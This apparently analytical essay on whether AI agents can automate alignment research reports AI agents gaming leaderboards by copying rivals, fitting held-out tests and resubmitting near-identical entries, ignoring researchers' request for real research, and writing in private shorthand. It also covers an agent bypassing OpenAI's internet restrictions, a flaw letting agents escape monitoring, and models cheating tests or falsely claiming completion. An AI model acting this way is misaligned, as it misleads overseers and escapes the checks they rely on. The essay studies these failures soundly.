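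The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers.

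| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The Personas reviewer thought that the agent had hand-picked its five traits, which included cheerful, cautious and verbose. The agent had also trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, so its apparent control over the trait might be circular. In a fair comparison, the agent's method, which changes the model's weights, had no advantage over a rival method that steers the model's internal activity, and the reviewer wondered what the agent's method was for.

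The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The paper also proposed an alarm based on the model's confidence, but the reviewer thought this idea closely followed published work.

### Good ideas, quickly abandoned

The agents' main problem was that they gave up on ideas too quickly after the first disappointing results. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a negative result. Both relied on small or artificial datasets. They also began with their most ambitious ideas, so rejecting those quickly left them with the least interesting ones.

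A simple calculation shows how this habit can lose good ideas. Suppose three of an agent's six ideas would work, but a small experiment detects a working idea only 30% of the time. An agent that drops every idea after one failed test has a 34% chance of discarding all three good ones (0.7³). Giving each idea a second independent test reduces that chance to about 12% (0.49³). These numbers are invented, but both agents could have afforded a second round of tests, because they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

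The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, including the hand-picked traits. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool. They responded to the criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither started again. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

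These results suggest that research taste is more than one skill. Claude could propose sensible directions and list serious faults in a finished draft. A question-answering system could do either job. Claude did worst at deciding mid-project that the faults were serious enough to change course, which is the judgement agents are supposed to contribute. A person who looked at the results after five hours and read the reviews might have sent the agent back to explore. That would take a few interventions per project, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't test it.

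The AI reviewers may also be less useful than they look. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The assignment may have caused part of the failure. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which made a paper about a negative result attractive. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but think a human researcher would have backtracked while there was still time to try something else.

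The researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, in case the first scaffold had caused the earlier problems. An outer loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money and time left. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing its chosen method at scale or for writing. It found a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas Claude had relied mainly on artificial changes. Like Claude, it ended with a negative result and no new contribution.

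A better scaffold might still help. After some pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, and it made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the research agents had.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who conceived the study, were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself explosively. They discuss this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and they plan to repeat the evaluations regularly with newer models. The faults in the papers seem too basic for reviewer bias to explain the rejections. But the study covers only two models from mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

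### Agents with a leaderboard

Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. Agents behaved less well at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation whose alignment team described three of its own runs in August 2026. Typically, four to six Claude agents worked on one task for about 16 hours. Whenever an agent submitted a hypothesis and a result, the system scored the submission on a held-out test and posted the score to a shared leaderboard.

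The team also ran "check-ins", in which researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. A judge model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

One task was to teach a model made-up bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could work out the missing members of a bundle from the others. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well, but the check-ins revealed cheating that the researcher had missed. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another was optimising directly against the held-out test. A third had decided that the scores were mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in the hope that one would score well by chance. The team thought this cheating did little damage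 to the run as a whole.

In another task, the agents had to train a backdoor into a model (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) and make it survive further training. They reached the top score almost immediately, so the score was no longer useful. Without being told to, they then built harder tests and used them to find a training method that worked. When the team repeated the run with one fewer agent, the agents did much the same.

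The team considers this by far its most successful run. It thinks the run went well because the agents had nothing left to gain from the score and so were free to pursue the score's purpose. This is good evidence that agents can show initiative, since a system that only answers questions would have needed a person to notice that the test was too easy. But the purpose was unusually easy to turn into a new test, because an agent could attack the backdoor harder and see whether it survived. The agents also described their work in increasingly private shorthand, which made it hard for people to check.

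The most open-ended task went worst. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading through the AI safety community, and a language model graded the post. The post barely changed over about 150 submissions, because the agents had worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. Researchers intervened and asked for real research, but the agents prioritized their original instruction to raise the score. A second run with a different Claude model and no intervention ended the same way.

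The check-ins showed stretches of useful work in the second run, although the researcher dismissed it as a failure. One agent restarted in a new session and began collecting data from the Alignment Forum, but it went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place on the leaderboard.

These cases suggest that the quality of the score matters more than how open-ended the task is. The instructions matter too. The team suspects that asking for evidence on only one side of a question may have led the agents to think misrepresentation was acceptable. But better instructions don't always help. In a separate personal project, a programmer told Claude that its true goal was to do well on a hidden test, but Claude still spent its last 13 submissions trying different random seeds to improve its score on another test.

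The team chose the three cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs. An agent can also lie in a check-in, and a question about whether it would behave differently without competition may have prompted the answer. The submissions are stronger evidence, and they show the repeated entries.

A person reading the results once an hour could have stopped the resubmissions on the blog post, and a fixed program could have rejected near-duplicates. Neither would have made the agents look for new evidence, because the grading gave them little reason to.

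### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure their own automation

AI companies have much more data on research agents than outside evaluators do, but most of it concerns tasks that people have already defined. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes its "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

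OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of it. Counting text may understate planning, since a decision to change direction can take one sentence and the resulting code thousands of lines. But people still set OpenAI's research priorities, so the agents probably did little planning by any measure.

Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't distinguish supplying a missing password from rescuing the whole experiment. Sending the Personas agent back to explore would also have counted as one intervention. OpenAI calculated success rates only for tasks whose outcome it could establish, which probably excludes much of the work where taste matters most.

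Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

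None of the measured work was at AL5, the level at which a system would identify the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. An agent can therefore lead a project in Anthropic's sense even if a person chose the question and decided the answer was good enough.

The index covers all of Anthropic's AI development, but the company also released figures on safety. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI was driving. If the AI-driven part is included in the research and development total, AI was driving about twice as large a share of the computing power for safety work as for other work. The figures cover only one week and don't show what kind of safety work it was. It could have been largely running standard tests.

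These self-measurements are still an improvement on some earlier evidence. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that judgement relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the top of the scale on most relevant tests.

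Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks Anthropic staff gave it in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. This seems to conflict with the two rejected papers. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Nobody told Claude how to find the fault, but anyone could see whether the crashes had stopped. The Personas agent had no comparable sign that it had answered its question.

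### Time horizons and tests of taste

Many forecasts of automated research rely on the 50% time horizon. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains this as the time people need to complete software tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. It says tasks that take a person weeks could come within range in 2027 if the trend continues.

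A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model works. It also doesn't measure taste, because somebody has already chosen the task and decided what counts as success. Suppose two models each complete half of the 12-hour experiments they attempt, but 30% of the experiments the first model chooses are worth running, compared with 5% for the second. Out of 100 attempts, the first completes about 15 useful experiments and the second two or three, even though their horizons are identical.

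Researchers have begun to test taste more directly. Baig and colleagues, Kanke, and Mule and colleagues all tested judgement about an idea before the work began. The agents in the shadow evaluations were already fairly good at proposing ideas but made mistakes later, so an agent that scores well on these tests might still make the same mistakes.

Anthropic came closer to testing those later decisions. It searched real sessions in which researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as a poor benchmark result, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a wrong turn. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step in 51% of the comparisons and Claude Mythos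 Preview's in 64%.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person's decision could have been better, so it warns that the test isn't a fair contest between people and models. A model with no better judgement than the researcher could win many comparisons just by choosing differently. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other. With 129 moments, the margin of error on each percentage is about 8 points either way, so the 13-point improvement is encouraging but imprecise. The judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own.

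A stronger test would carry out both suggestions from randomly chosen moments, including those when the researcher was right. This would take far more resources but would also show whether a model leaves good plans alone. Proposing one next step requires no agency, so the same test could show whether a question-answering system can provide this part of taste.

Anthropic argues that AI development could speed up even if Claude never develops good research taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Wen and colleagues suggest that diverse ideas might replace taste, and Chen and colleagues found that human directions didn't help their agents. Both results fit this argument, but they came from problems where attempts could be scored quickly. The argument is weaker for alignment research, where a method can fail without anything visibly breaking.

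### The pause in September 2026

Research that depends on agents can also stop when a company decides the agents are unsafe to run. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

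Under that wording, the models could still answer questions without tools. A safety researcher could paste in results and ask a model to interpret them, but could not have it open the files, run the next experiment or search the web. OpenAI had temporarily moved its best models from working as agents to something close to the question-answering arrangement.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, by its count 11 days after pausing them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on 23 October, after tightening security and barring internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

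It is unclear how much safety research stopped during the pause. The pause would have covered safety experiments that relied on agents built from the most capable models, but not those that used weaker ones. Some safety work by agents certainly continued, because OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments before it resumed training. The agents found previously unknown flaws in its software, some of which let them reach the live internet. This work suited agents well because an escape attempt has a clear result.

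OpenAI's earlier restrictions suggest that researchers can often switch models. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra, its most capable model. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Use of other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models used only about a quarter of the total computing power for reinforcement learning before the restrictions. The figures cover reinforcement learning in general, so the effect on safety research may have been different.

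Switching would not help with questions about the most capable models themselves, such as whether they try to evade monitoring. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. An 11-day interruption is short, but a laboratory that relied on its best agents for most of its safety research could lose them just when an incident had raised urgent questions.

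## Research whose results are hard to check

Some answers are hard to check whether they come from an agent or a predictor. Suppose a company asks whether a new training method will keep a much more capable model honest. An agent might run experiments for a week and report that it will, while a predictor might give a probability of 0.9. The company can read the agent's code and the predictor's record on other questions, but it can't confirm either answer without building the model and relying on it.

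### Three ways of judging research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate, which he calls "number go up", only requires checking whether a measurement improved. The Claude agents that raised their PGR scores were doing this kind of research. Normal science is harder to judge, because people have to ask whether an experiment was well designed or a hypothesis fits the data. Scientists have still been good at settling such questions, and Carlsmith credits experiments, which let them keep correcting their ideas, and formal methods, which let them check the mathematics. Fields where these methods are weaker have more trouble. For example, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and neuroscientists have limited access to the brain.

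Carlsmith calls research conceptual if it has neither kind of check, whatever sort of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. He does count philosophy and long-range forecasting, where experts still disagree widely. Alignment researchers disagree too, and Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, even though both were honest.

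Honesty matters because people often judge research partly by who produced it. Most readers can't evaluate a string theory textbook by working through the physics, so they rely on peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. They can usually assume that human researchers are trying to get things right, but they have less evidence of this for an AI system.

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science. He is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. But somebody would still have to combine many kinds of evidence to judge whether this AI was safe, which is partly conceptual work.

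### Using checkable research to evaluate the rest

Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research could improve the methods people use to evaluate conceptual research. He suggests several experiments:

- Keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those readers.
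- Train a model only on text from before a certain date and score its forecasts of what happened next.
- Train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark, as evidence of how it will do on problems they can't.

All of these experiments are practical, and research agents could run many versions of them. But each one needs somebody who knows the answer. A person who plants a mistake in an argument knows it is a mistake, whereas the most dangerous mistakes in alignment research may be ones the whole field shares. A method that passes all these tests would deserve more trust, but using it on a question nobody can answer would still be an extrapolation.

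### Does the researcher need goals of its own?

Carlsmith argues that a scheming AI must understand its own situation, make plans and have long-term goals, and he doubts that alignment research requires all of these. The field has a long-term aim, but a system that contributes to the field might pursue only short-term targets, as in process-based supervision. A system that studies another model's internals may also need to know very little about its own situation. He therefore thinks non-agentic AI might be able to do some kinds of alignment research, although he doesn't say which.

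Carlsmith has also heard the opposite view, that any AI able to do science as well as the best humans would start asking what it really wants and then turn against people. He doesn't examine this argument in depth, but he points out that it implies strong predictions about the science that humans could do with AI that isn't scheming.

If a laboratory had to use AI that might be scheming, Carlsmith would be more hopeful about getting safe empirical or formal work from it than about getting safe conceptual work, because people can check empirical and formal results more thoroughly. Good checking can therefore partly make up for not knowing an AI's goals. An AI's lack of goals does less to make up for poor checking, because the AI can still be wrong about a conceptual question, and people would have just as much trouble noticing the error.

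### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated alignment research could fail catastrophically even if no agent is scheming. It places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks lack them and experts may reasonably disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly. The paper focuses on hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence.

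Physicists eventually corrected that mistake with better experiments and a better theory, but alignment researchers may not get the same chance. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) compares the problem to testing a drug. Giving the drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give the wrong answer.

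Griffin thinks companies can get fairly safe and direct feedback when they train AI to be productive. Even a vague task, such as writing a good document about company culture, may eventually affect profits. But nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct its training. Automated alignment research could therefore fall behind the development of more capable AI even if alignment is solvable.

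*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a research programme whose final product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that dangers assessed at 1% are real about 1% of the time, and it has to show that the risk is low. Producing it involves at least two tasks that are hard to supervise. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they have to decide how much an honesty test or an experiment on a weaker model reveals about the next agent. They then have to combine this evidence, allowing for how the results depend on each other.

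People would make most of these judgements at first, while agents ran the experiments. But even an agent that runs a routine test makes small fuzzy decisions, such as which behaviours to look for and how to present the results. Later, agents might also write the safety assessments and invent the measurements. A flaw in a measurement would affect all the research that used it.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

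Human research contains errors too, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch. One is that training on human feedback removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose a model's reports contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 76 and miss 24. If training then eliminates exactly the kinds of error they caught, the next set of reports contains 8 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones. Reviewers catch about 10 of these and miss about 14. The research has improved, but by less than it seems to have. The number of errors that reviewers catch has fallen by 86%, while the number they miss has fallen by only 43%. (These numbers are invented.)

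AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model taking it. A reviewer might not think to check the file name. The volume of AI research could also pressure reviewers to read quickly, and some arguments about superintelligence may use concepts that no human can follow.

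The paper cites figures from developers as evidence that their current models produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates are alarming, but they come from cases the developers detected. The paper has no measurement of how many AI errors get past reviewers or how this compares with human research.

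### Ten papers and one hidden assumption

Research can also mislead people even when every paper is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* imagines ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. The example has no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative.

Suppose the probability of scheming is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, before anyone reads the ten papers. Each paper reports a reassuring result. If the shared theory is right, the probability of such a result is 0.9 when the agent is safe and 0.45 when it is scheming, so each paper halves the odds of scheming. An assessor who treats the papers as independent multiplies the odds by (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, which lowers the probability of scheming to about 0.024%.

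Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, whether or not the agent is scheming. If it is wrong, a scheming agent produces reassuring results just as often as a safe one, so the papers provide no information. The assessor should then multiply the original odds by

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101.

The probability of scheming is now about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher. The same method gives the other results in the table.

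| Evidence | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| No papers | 20% |
| Ten papers, treated as independent | 0.024% |
| Ten papers, with a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong | 2.5% |
| A hundred such papers | 2.4% |
| Ten such papers and one that doesn't rely on the theory | 1.2% |
| Ten such papers, after tests reduce the chance that the theory is wrong to 1% | 0.27% |

Ninety more papers of the same kind barely reduce the risk, while a single paper that uses a different approach halves it. This is a serious problem for automated research because copies of one model can quickly write ninety similar papers. The copies also share their training, so they are more likely than a varied group of people to rely on the same assumption without noticing.

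An assessor could have an agent select a few key papers, which would make the dependencies easier to trace. But the assessor would then have to trust the agent's selection.

### Two remedies and their gaps

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers two ways to train agents for tasks that people can't judge reliably. One is to train them on easier tasks and rely on generalisation. For example, a laboratory might want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. It could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which have known answers. This might teach the agent a lot about what makes models honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may only learn to predict bad tests. To know how well the skill transferred, the laboratory would need either a much better theory of generalisation or a better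 way to judge the experiments the agent designs.

The second remedy, scalable oversight, is meant to provide that better way. Many versions, such as factored cognition, break a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of these will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. That is acceptable if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows whether this is generally true in alignment research.

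Combining the pieces is harder. In a debate between two AI systems, the claim can be a deductive argument, so one faulty step defeats it. A safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other, and existing methods don't handle that dependence well. A judge who sees only one of the ten papers might evaluate it perfectly and never learn that the other nine rely on the same theory.

If a laboratory rewards agents for research that people approve of, the agents may learn to produce convincing errors. If it rewards them only on tasks with objective scores, it has to hope that their good judgement carries over to tasks that lack such scores.

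A predictor such as Scientist AI would avoid the first danger, because its training doesn't reward it for pleasing anyone. Bengio and colleagues argue that people could trust its answers because it learns only to explain a fixed set of data. It might also be better at combining evidence. In the example of the ten papers, its Explainer could propose the statement "the shared theory is correct". The Predictor would then consider both the case where the theory is true and the case where it is false, and could arrive at 2.5%. If the Explainer never proposed that statement, the Predictor might report about 0.024%, with no intention to deceive.

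A predictor such as Scientist AI also relies on generalisation, because it would have to judge claims unlike the few plain facts in its training data. Researchers can test how well it does this on claims that are hidden from it or that people settle later. They can't include claims about whether an alignment method will work on a superintelligence until somebody has built one.

### What automated proofs can settle

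Formal alignment work should benefit more than conceptual work as AI becomes better at writing proofs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists convincing but false proofs among the errors of current models. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can reject such proofs. A laboratory could therefore accept a verified proof from a question-answering system, an agent or even a scheming AI, as long as people had chosen the theorem and the checker was secure.

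A proof assistant can't determine whether a theorem is relevant to a real AI system. For example, machine-checking the short proof of the safety bound for Scientist AI would add little confidence, because the doubt is about whether the bound's assumptions hold for a real network.

Automated proof would therefore make one part of the work much faster and leave people to judge the definitions and assumptions. That could still be very valuable, because a researcher could try several definitions in a day, see what follows from each and discard those with absurd consequences. Automated proof would help less with the rest of alignment research, where Carlsmith considers formal methods less central than experiments.

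### The case for optimism

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that researchers can make much of alignment measurable. They can score weak-to-strong supervision by performance gap recovered (PGR) and use automated audits to measure how well a finished model behaves. In other areas, they could write a detailed marking scheme, let agents optimise against it, and revise it when the agents find loopholes. Leike still expects human alignment researchers to be able to follow the work of an AI researcher at about their level, since it is in their own field.

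Leike suggests that if models continue to lack research taste, laboratories could train them on examples of good taste, or let them try many ideas and keep the interesting results. Laboratories could also have models replicate the most important findings many times. Even if none of this worked, automating the engineering would let people get much more done, because decisions that require taste take up only a small fraction of their time.

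Replication protects well against accidents, such as a lucky training run, but much less against a shared assumption, because copies of one model may repeat the original mistake. One commenter on Leike's post also objected that although researchers can calculate PGR, it may not reflect the problem they care about. Wen and colleagues got a weak result when they tried a high-scoring method on a production model, which gives this objection some support.

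*Alignment is not solved* concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its work on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit from reasoning, so they gave the techniques little to improve. When another commenter raised the danger of correlated errors, Leike agreed it was worth worrying about. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they can notice such errors and change the agents' instructions. This would work only for errors that people can recognise.

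Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies will spend heavily on better methods of evaluation, because they also want AI to do other work that is hard to evaluate, such as devising business strategies or finding new approaches to curing cancer. But he warns that these methods may arrive too late, after AI has become much more capable and more likely to scheme. Mistakes in those fields are also usually easier to recover from than mistakes in alignment research.

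Another reply is that people will know AI research is unreliable and give it less weight. A commenter on the AI Security Institute's paper expects the main harm to be wasted effort, with millions of AI-written papers changing people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. The example of the ten papers partly supports this. An assessor who allowed a 10% chance of some unknown flaw in all ten would reach 2.5% without identifying the shared theory. But one who allowed only 1% would reach 0.27%, and the papers wouldn't show which allowance was right.
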